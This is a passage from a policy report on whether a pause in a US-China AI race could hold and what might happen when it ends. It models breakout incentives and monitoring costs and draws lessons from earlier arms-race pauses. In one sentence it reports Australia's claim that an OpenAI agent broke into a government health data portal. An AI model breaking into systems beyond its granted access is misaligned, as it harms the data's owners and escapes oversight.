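An agreement could also rely less on inspectors and more on the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that would enforce an agreement inside the hardware. It judges agreements by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the race. If countries only verify compliance, they keep chips that they can use to race at any moment. Chips that blocked forbidden programmes would make a sudden breakout harder, but only as long as nobody found a way around the block.

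### When the rivals are nearly equal

The 18.9-month figure also depends on a weak follower, whose own research proceeds as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The estimates cited earlier put China's compute between about 6 and 29 percent of America's. As before, every follower in the table starts six months behind.

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after a year | Last supportable month | With monitoring at half the cost |
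|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 7% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 8.0 | about 25 |
| 18% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.5 | about 18 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | Never | about 11 |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | Never | about 5 |

Gan gives all of these figures except the last four in the final column, which come from applying the same test to Gan's catch-up times. A stronger follower starts with a shorter window, which also closes faster. More compute increases a follower's own research but not what it can learn from a halted leader.

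This is discouraging for the United States and China, because a catch-up time of seven to nine months seemed more likely than twelve. In this example, an agreement would then last eight months at best and might not start at all. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could sustain a pause for one to two years. The cost of monitoring determines whether close rivals can have an agreement at all, while for unequal rivals it affects only how long the agreement lasts.

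Plan A would go further and bring the two countries level, because both would work under the same ceiling. A secret advance would then put the country that cheated ahead from the first day. If any lead at all were decisive, no amount of monitoring would help. Otherwise, the window is the time a secret programme needs to build a decisive lead, which Gan calculates with the same formula used for the speed of a restart. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead is. If it is six months of ordinary full-speed progress, a pause between equals is never supportable. If it is nine months, the pause is supportable until month 5.7; if twelve, until month 12.4; and if eighteen, the whole takeoff period, until month 22.8.

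How long the pause lasts also depends on how the countries expect a race to turn out. Suppose the leader would end up with 60 percent of the control instead of half. The follower then gets less from the pause and even less from a race, but a successful breakout is worth just as much to it, so the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. At 55 percent, it lasts 25.7 months. A pause therefore lasts longer if both sides expect to do about equally well in a race, but not as long if they are close enough in capability or compute for either to get ahead quickly.

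### Reasons to doubt the dates

Gan chose the scores, and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Other scores give very different agreements. Gan also tries the game with the risks from the takeoff scenario used elsewhere in the paper, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than respond to a breakout, so no monitoring can deter the follower. The leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the window is too short. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, a pause is worth so little that the agreement runs out after 0.1 months, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

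So there is little reason to quote 18.9 months as a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust. It holds in every variant that has a window, because it depends only on compute growing while the frontier is halted.

In the game, monitoring's only drawback is that it uses resources, but real inspections also reveal secrets. A foreign official who learns enough about a data centre to confirm that nobody is training a frontier model there may also learn how to copy its methods or attack it. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare for this reason. Including this drawback in the game would make the pause end sooner. The game also leaves out false alarms, so a country never restarts because of a breach that did not happen.

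A follower that breaks out of the pause can overtake the leader and still finish second. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader notices nothing for the whole 36 months. The follower overtakes the frozen leader, but then it has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule with eight times its old research capacity, gets through the takeoff period in under four months and finishes first, at month 39.6. The game counts being overtaken at the frozen frontier as a strategic defeat, but this breakout is worth something only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use its better AI before the leader catches up.

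This reassuring result also assumes a weak follower. With 7 percent of the leader's compute, the follower would reach the end of the takeoff period around month 37 under the same equations, more than two months before the leader. A Chinese programme with as much compute as outside estimates suggest might therefore win outright if the United States really noticed nothing for three years.

### Could each country want the pause for its own sake?

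In Gan's model, countries always want to cheat, and monitoring holds them back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the May 2026 model of two rival states introduced earlier, shows when states might not want to cheat. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of losing control of the superintelligence it builds, while a state that pauses puts safety first and runs no such risk. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, whichever state caused it.

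Take two equal states in a winner-take-all race, so that W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent when there is little uncertainty, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

When a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), this comes to 0.57 and the state races. When a catastrophe is twice as bad (C = 2), it comes to 0.45 and the state prefers to pause. The state's preference switches when C is about 1.6. The next table applies the paper's formulas to equal states in the three cases the paper illustrates.

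| Case | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to do so, as in the second table of North and South. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds because there is less to race for. Uncertainty lowers them because it makes racing a less reliable way to win; in the second case, racing raises the chance of winning only from 50 to 68 percent.

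The paper describes this uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, who would build it, and when. In its equations, however, one of the states always builds it, so the uncertainty measures only how much speed and a head start decide who wins. The model would need a fourth outcome, in which the states pay for a race but none of them builds superintelligence, to represent a government that suspects superintelligence is impossible.

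A mutual pause is harder to keep if one state is well ahead. When the capability gap is slightly larger than the boost a state gets from racing, the laggard will pause only if C reaches about 3.6. The laggard would probably lose anyway, so it has more to gain from rushing. The leader would pause alone once C was above 1.4, so between those two values only the leader pauses.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion with less machinery. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. If one side builds it, it either wins or loses control and everyone is doomed. A country that trusts its rival to pause should pause too if

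chance of doom > value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom)

For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The formula does not include how bad losing the race would be, because nobody is racing when the country makes its choice. Fear of losing matters only if the country doubts that the other side has stopped.

RAND's researchers get the same two kinds of game by comparing the gain from racing with the danger of rushed development. Suppose that racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, and being first is worth 8 more than being second. The gain from racing is then 30 percent of 8, or 2.4. If the danger lowers each country's expected payoff by more than 2.4, mutual restraint is stable. If it lowers it by less, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma again. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies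 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that counting risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reason for racing is also a reason to stop, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could itself start a war between great powers.

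### Where the models disagree

The dispute is partly about how large the risk of catastrophe is. If one country advancing alone carried a 35 percent risk in Gan's example, instead of 20 percent, a successful breakout would score less than the pause. Neither country would then want to cheat, even if it were sure to get away with it, and the shrinking window would no longer matter. The countries would still need to convince each other that they saw the danger in the same way, but that is easier than policing them.

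What governments value matters as much as the risks they face. In Gan's model, governments care four times as much about control as about bare survival. If they instead cared four times as much about survival as about control, and all the risks stayed the same, each country would prefer to pause whatever its rival did.

More fear does not always make a pause more stable, though. In the May 2026 model, the danger depends only on how carefully the winner behaves, so a second racer does not add to it. Gan assumes that two racing programmes are more dangerous than one, which seems more realistic because either could go wrong. Under that assumption, the threat to restart can stop being credible when a two-way race becomes too dangerous. A country's fear of what its own programme might do still makes a pause more stable, but fear of two programmes running at once can undermine it if a country that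 cheats alone still expects to come out well.

They also treat time differently. In the May 2026 model, states choose once, compute does not grow, and no window shrinks. A pause removes the entire risk of losing control, and then one of the states goes on to win. The paper acknowledges that if states could choose repeatedly, they might pause only until more safety work was worth less to them than getting ahead of their rival. The pause would then also end eventually, for a reason unrelated to monitoring.

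Which model is closer to the truth depends largely on how governments see the danger, and the evidence on that is mixed. The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, not government officials. In the largest survey, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The paper's evidence of official concern is mainly American and British measures and international summits from 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

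More recent evidence is mixed. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. They also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement, also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Neither government gives anything up by making public statements about human control, while the chip restrictions are a way of competing. The official talk of "superintelligence" is also weak evidence of what the leaders expect, since Trump and his officials use the word for AI in general.

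Evidence on the winner's advantage is no clearer. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so losing a round has not so far meant staying behind. The LessWrong post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects this to change near superintelligence, when a country that is months behind might never catch up. If governments believe him, they will treat W as close to 1 and be tempted to break out.

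Monitoring would be easier to test. The two governments could let inspectors into a few data centres, hide some forbidden training runs there, and measure how many runs the inspectors found, how much the inspections cost and how many secrets they exposed. The governments could do this without stopping any research.

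## What happened when earlier arms races restarted after a pause?

Governments have halted and resumed arms races before. The closest case to an AI pause is the moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, which ended much as critics of such a pause fear.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the talks but did not promise to stop, and Soviet tests continued until 3 November. The two countries never signed an agreement to pause testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume after giving notice, and Khrushchev replied that his country would not test unless the West did. A few weeks later France, which had made no promise to stop testing, tested its first bomb.

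The talks stalled over inspections. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023), Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would expose their exaggerated claims about their weapons. By May 1961 the Americans and British had cut their demand from 20 inspections a year to 12. The Soviet Union offered three and wanted a veto over the body in charge of them.

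Both sides prepared to resume nuclear testing. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a history written for the Department of Energy by a physicist who had helped to run the tests, describes the American preparations. The United States had dismantled most of its test sites and disbanded the task force that ran tests in the Pacific, but its two weapons laboratories kept most of their experienced staff and continued to design bombs. In the summer of 1961 officials quietly improved tunnels at the Nevada test site and charged part of the work to Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting other countries' underground explosions. They worried that if the work became public, the United States would appear to be negotiating in bad faith, but reporters toured the site in July and wrote about the tunnels.

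President Kennedy was under pressure to resume testing first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged him in February to resume if 60 days of talks produced nothing, and in a July poll Americans favoured resuming by more than two to one. A panel of scientists told him that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, that there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. He decided to prepare for underground tests but wait.

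In late July Khrushchev told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that the crisis over Berlin had added to the pressure. On 30 August, two weeks after East Germany closed the border in Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume testing. It cited the Western military build-up and the French tests, and claimed that the United States was only waiting for a pretext. The first Soviet test came two days later. American officials concluded from the size of the test programme that the Soviet Union had been preparing for it throughout the negotiations.

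The figures below come from the Arms Control Association.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it set off 45 explosions in the first 65 days, according to the American history. That was about 21 a month, compared with an average of three a month in 1958. The largest Soviet test also grew from 2.9 megatons in 1958 to about 50 in 1961 by most estimates, or 63 by the estimate in Ogle's history. American tests were more numerous in 1962 than before the moratorium, but none came near the 15 megatons of the largest American test, in 1954.

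The Soviet Union averaged 34.5 nuclear tests a year from 1959 to 1962, almost exactly its 1958 rate, so by that measure it made up for every test it had skipped during the halt. The United States carried out 106 tests in those four years, about a third of what it would have done at its 1958 rate. The comparison is rough because both countries had hurried to finish tests before the halt, and the United States hurried again in 1962 because it expected a ban.

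It is also hard to say how much of the surge the moratorium caused. The number of tests by the two countries had already more than doubled between 1957 and 1958. The Berlin crisis and a new generation of missiles that needed warheads then gave them more reason to test. They might have tested just as intensively in 1961 and 1962 if they had never stopped.

### How the Americans restarted, and how safely

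The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed. Ogle's editors attribute this speed mostly to luck. Work on nuclear rockets, peaceful explosions and test detection had kept the Nevada site and its contractors busy. There was no such work in the Pacific, and atmospheric tests there did not begin until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test. The time needed to restart therefore depended on which people and equipment had stayed in use during the pause, whereas Gan's model holds that time constant.

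The editors, who had all worked with Ogle, wanted the United States to remain ready to test, so they had a reason to stress how painful the delay had been. The evidence for what happened afterwards is harder to dismiss. The Joint Chiefs supported the 1963 test ban treaty on the condition that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. The Air Force maintained special aircraft and held exercises, but the money went elsewhere as a restart came to seem less likely, and the programme ended in 1975. A country that promises to keep an AI programme on standby for ten years could face the same problem.

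The record on safety is mixed. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the first American tests after the restart were small and mostly underground because of concern about fallout. In that respect the restart was more careful than the testing of the 1950s, when an American test poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But American engineers had little practice at containing underground explosions. Before the first test, advisers thought measurable fallout outside the site was extremely unlikely. Minutes after the explosion, radioactive material began pouring out of the tunnel, and the laboratory lost nearly all of its data.

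Some of the tests in space were riskier. In May 1962 scientists warned that two planned explosions, Starfish and Urraca, might disturb the Earth's radiation belts. Conrad Longmire, a Los Alamos physicist, predicted that any effect would be minor, "if detectable at all". Kennedy's science adviser questioned the need for one of the explosions, but officials kept it in the programme. According to Ogle, the deciding argument was apparently that the president would not want to seem to give in to British scientists. In July Starfish created a new radiation belt that damaged several satellites, and the government later dropped Urraca. Haste may have contributed to this mistake, but so did national pride and ignorance of what such an explosion would do.

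During the moratorium, the United States approved some new warheads for its arsenal without testing them, because its designers trusted their calculations. Later tests showed that some worked and others did not. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that the designers had totally failed to recognise their own ignorance. He was arguing for more testing, but an AI pause could create a similar problem if it allowed companies to develop new methods without trying them in large training runs. They might restart with many designs that they trusted but had never tested at scale.

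### The road to the 1963 treaty

In August 1963, less than two years after the Soviet restart, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 with speeding up the talks. The restart may also have helped by adding to public anger about fallout, but Kennedy had discussed a limited ban with the British prime minister in the summer of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

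The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded by leaving underground tests legal. The hardest question was how to verify a ban on those tests, and countries still disagreed about it. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, without inspectors on each other's territory. The United States carried out 45 tests in 1964, more than in any year before 1958. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but countries kept competing to design better weapons and tested them underground.

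### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked for longer. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship fleets and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of capital ships (the largest warships) and Japan 315,000. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the break until the end of 1936.

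The five navies focused on what the limits allowed. The 1922 treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, so the powers built cruisers up to the size limit. The United States and Japan turned unfinished warships into aircraft carriers. Countries were free to improve aircraft, which by 1941 could sink a battleship. Some countries also cheated on weight. Italy's new battleships of 1934 were thousands of tons heavier than it admitted.

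Safety suffered during the halt as well as after it. Japanese designers tried to get the most out of small hulls and loaded them with so many weapons that the ships became unstable. One of these ships, the torpedo boat Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing about 100 men. Developers who had to keep AI training runs below a fixed size would have a similar reason to get as much capability as possible out of small models with methods they understood poorly.

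Japan resented its smaller share, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The treaty powers used those two years to prepare. Japan secretly designed the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the old 35,000-ton limit, and began building it in November 1937. Britain started two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaties expired, and three more by the end of July. But it had closed much of its armour industry during the long break, and later had to order some armour from Czechoslovakia.

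The naval race resumed at once and accelerated as war came closer. In July 1940, a month after France fell, the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent. The end of the treaties made the buildup legal, but countries built more ships because of Japanese expansion in China, German rearmament and finally the war. The treaties had delayed an expensive competition for 14 years without resolving Japan's objections to the balance of power. A weaker successor treaty of 1936 never included Japan, and its limits on ship size did not last long.

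### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In the third case, the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme while a treaty banning such weapons was in force. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and possessing them. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and signed it, then greatly enlarged its programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in 1973. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

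The convention had no inspectors, and it allowed work on vaccines and other defences, much of which uses the same microbes and equipment as weapons research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its laboratories. The visits stopped within a few years because the three countries could not agree on the terms.

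The Soviet Union ran a huge covert germ weapons programme for more than 15 years, which looks like the worst case for monitoring. Yet it gained no decisive advantage, and the United States did not restart its own programme when it found out, because it had nuclear weapons and germ weapons would have added little. In Gan's game, this is a case where winning is worth too little for cheating to change the outcome, which few people expect to be true of superintelligence.

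### What has happened since New START expired?

The most recent case is still unfolding. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. That month, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which the two countries would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked.

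The talks made little progress. Russia had offered to keep the limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but the United States wanted a better agreement that would include China. When the six months ended in August, the two governments were not negotiating. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that also has a strong interest in blaming Washington.

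Other countries' arsenals make a replacement treaty harder to negotiate. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) reports that Russia wants future talks to cover British and French weapons too. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal of nearly 300 warheads and stop publishing the arsenal's size. In August NBC reported that the Pentagon was studying a strategy that puts more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons.

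Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to another Sputnik article, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). Such a statement does not limit anyone's weapons.

These events show that a cap can lapse without an immediate surge like that of 1961, but not that both countries have stayed below the old limits. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so outsiders have had less and less information about either arsenal. Both countries also keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. This reserve is a small overhang, and it can make each country nervous about the other even if neither uses it.

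### Two research pauses that ended quietly

Scientists have also paused research without an arms race following. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

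Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses Asilomar to argue that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. Later events partly support this. Within about two years, several groups, including the new company Genentech, were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the government had not yet certified as safe, then had to repeat their work with an approved one. Rivals did race once there was money to be made, but the safety rules survived because the laboratories could lose the government grants they depended on.

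The second pause relied on government control of funding from the start. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the United States stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. By early 2019 it had approved two influenza projects, so the field did not rush to catch up. The dispute about the risks continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding of such research.

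Few laboratories could do these virus experiments, and no company was waiting to sell the results. The pause applied only to recipients of American funding, but there is little sign that foreign laboratories used it to get ahead. A main reason may be that getting ahead offered no large reward.

### What carries over to AI?

The agreements that lasted longest covered things that rivals could see. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces around the world. A large AI training run is harder to detect than an atmospheric test but easier to detect than work in a germ laboratory, because a data centre is hard to hide but outsiders cannot see how its chips are being used. Small-scale research on better methods is much closer to the germ laboratory. If a pause covered only the largest runs, companies would probably put their effort into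 whatever remained legal, as naval powers did with cruisers when treaties limited battleships and nuclear powers did with underground tests when atmospheric ones were banned.

More parties make an agreement harder to keep. France gave Khrushchev an excuse to resume testing, and China, Britain and France now complicate a successor to New START. An AI pause between the United States and China would have to deal with other countries and with individual companies, several of which could restart on their own if their governments allowed it. Governments ran all of the few nuclear test programmes. The two American laboratories competed, and the director of Los Alamos was furious when Kennedy let the other laboratory test first, but neither could test without the president's permission.

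Commercial pressure was also much weaker in the arms races than it is in AI. The United States did not lose customers to Soviet suppliers when it paused nuclear tests. Shipyards lost orders during the naval holiday, but they could not resume building battleships without a buyer. Of these cases, only the race for insulin involved incentives like those AI companies face, and its competitors were a handful of small laboratories.

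The largest difference between these races and an AI race may be speed. Yamato took four years to build, which gave other navies time to respond. In 1961 the United States had only two days' notice of the Soviet tests, but it could wait months to run its own large tests because it already had thousands of warheads. Bombs also could not help design their successors. If AI systems speed up their own development, a follower that starts eight months late might find the race already over.

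## Which geopolitical conditions would make a restarted AI race more dangerous?

The Berlin crisis gave the Soviet Union an extra reason to hurry when it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. An AI race would also restart amid the rivals' other disputes. Its speed would depend largely on compute and the length of the pause, while politics would have more influence on whether the rivals began to attack each other's data centres.

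### A breakdown that each side blames on the other

A pause that ends in a disputed accusation of cheating can leave two governments trusting each other less than before it began, whether or not the accusation is true. For example, American inspectors in China might find a large cluster running behind a locked door. China says its army uses the cluster to forecast the weather, but the United States calls it a breach and resumes training. If China was telling the truth, its leaders conclude that the Americans wanted an excuse, and they may tell their public so even if they were lying. Anyone who proposes a second pause then has to explain why it would go better than the first.

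The United States and China already have grievances against each other. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, while Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. Accidents would add to the suspicion. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports Australia's claim that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If an agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems during a pause, Beijing would have to guess whether a company had lost control of it or the American government had sent it.

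A government may also look for a breach because it has come to dislike the agreement. Friedman argues that Plan A gives Chinese companies time to catch up, which Washington would find hard to accept, while Beijing would regard a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspectors who can establish whether someone broke a rule still cannot make a government content with its position under the agreement. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

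This danger is smaller if a country can leave the agreement without accusing anyone. Friedman favours withdrawal periods, outside bodies to settle disputes, and concessions that either side can reverse. A government that can leave lawfully has less need for an excuse, though it may still want one to give its own voters.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, for Nvidia and other companies. China claims the island as its territory. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan as a pause ended, the supply would stop just when the United States and China most wanted chips for their first large training runs.

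War would affect the two countries unequally. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If war stopped American compute from growing while China's own factories doubled Chinese compute every year, China would catch up in a little over three years. Chinese factories probably could not sustain that pace, because they still depend on foreign machinery. But a government that expected to lose the restarted race might risk war anyway.

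Beijing would also be cutting off its own chip supply, because TSMC makes the American chips that Chinese companies use. That gives it a reason for restraint, but one that weakens as the chip trade shrinks. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The rule capped shipments at half the number going to American customers, and the chips carried a 25 percent tariff.

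Beijing then held back imports to make its companies buy Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s ended up waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). On 16 November Washington also barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them. Trump now wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His commerce secretary has favoured sales and his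 treasury secretary is more hawkish, so the policy could change again.

A chip shortage would make the race safer in one respect. The response window shrinks during a pause because compute grows, and a shortage would slow that growth. In Gan's model, a follower whose research capacity grew half as fast would need 13.3 months instead of 12 to catch a halted leader. The main dangers of a Taiwan crisis at the restart are therefore war and the fear of falling behind permanently.

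This condition would matter much less if both countries had enough chip factories at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that the United States build them. New factories take years to build, so they would help more after a long pause than after a short one.

### AI programmes under government or military control

A government that took over its leading AI companies could end the competition among them. In Gan's model of companies, fewer competitors mean a lower risk of catastrophe. But the takeover would probably make competition with other countries more dangerous. A rival country can regard a company's new AI system as a product, but it would have to treat the same system as a possible weapon if an army had trained it.

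In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would respond before the project was finished. Satellites could easily spot the site, an enemy could attack it, and many of the researchers the project needed would be Chinese citizens. They expect that such a project would typically end in extreme escalation.

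Neither country has gone that far. The leading American developers are still private. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Friedman doubts that an American president could quickly take command of the industry, since Congress controls federal spending, courts protect property, and states influence energy and construction. China can direct its companies more easily.

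A pause might remove some of these obstacles. If an agreement like Plan A failed, each government would already have an inventory of its country's AI chips, staff to supervise them and perhaps the legal powers for a takeover.

Military use of AI adds a separate danger. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. They worry most about weaker nuclear states, which might let AI decide on a launch because they fear losing the ability to retaliate. The Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. But Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to Rediff, the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen also covers other major military actions.

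Government involvement would be less worrying if it were limited to licensing and inspection, or if foreign inspectors kept their access to state projects. It could also help, because a government can promise restraint only for programmes it controls.

### More countries at the frontier

During a pause, countries that are far behind can approach the frontier because it stops moving. A country with a sixteenth of the compute that the frontier requires would have enough after two years if its compute doubled every six months. It would still need researchers and good methods, but methods spread, and open-weight models would give it a start.

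More competitors also mean more chances for one to misread another. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a 5 percent chance per year of mistaking a given rival's ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Two countries make two such judgements, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent a year. Five countries make twenty, which raises the chance to about 64 percent. The risk would be lower if countries shared intelligence, and might be higher if they copied each other's mistakes.

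No company outside the United States and China is close to the frontier today. Friedman points out that other countries' power lies in the supply chain. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could demand security guarantees, exemptions or access to technology in return for joining a pause, and some might use that access to build their own AI programmes. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Such a ban would slow the spread of compute, but it would also give other countries a reason to buy Chinese equipment.

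Third countries would add the most danger to a restarted race if the two large powers had left them out of the agreement for years, because a newcomer would then reach the frontier without inspectors, a hotline or any practice in using either. They would add less after a short pause, or if they had joined the agreement before they could compete.

### Inspectors leave and governments stop talking

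Inspectors would be in the data centres to enforce the pause, so their mandate would probably end with it. Each government would then lose its best view of the other's work just as that work became more dangerous. Contacts between officials, by contrast, let a government ask whether an incident was an accident before it retaliates.

The United States and China have established contacts on AI but have made no start on inspection. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, and in September they formally established it, along with a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent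 warned that the two sides "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After returning from Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that, as of 21 November, nobody had explained what the guardrails would require, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Another Trump–Xi summit was due in Miami in December.

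The incident channel also needs institutions that do not yet exist. The policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to pass on and assign technical staff to the work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

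A restart would not cause this loss of contact if inspection and the hotline had their own agreements that stayed in force after the pause. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests a similar separation for the present talks, which he thinks would go better if the governments discussed chip exports at other meetings. A dispute over chips would then be less likely to close the hotline.

### Fear that a rival is about to win

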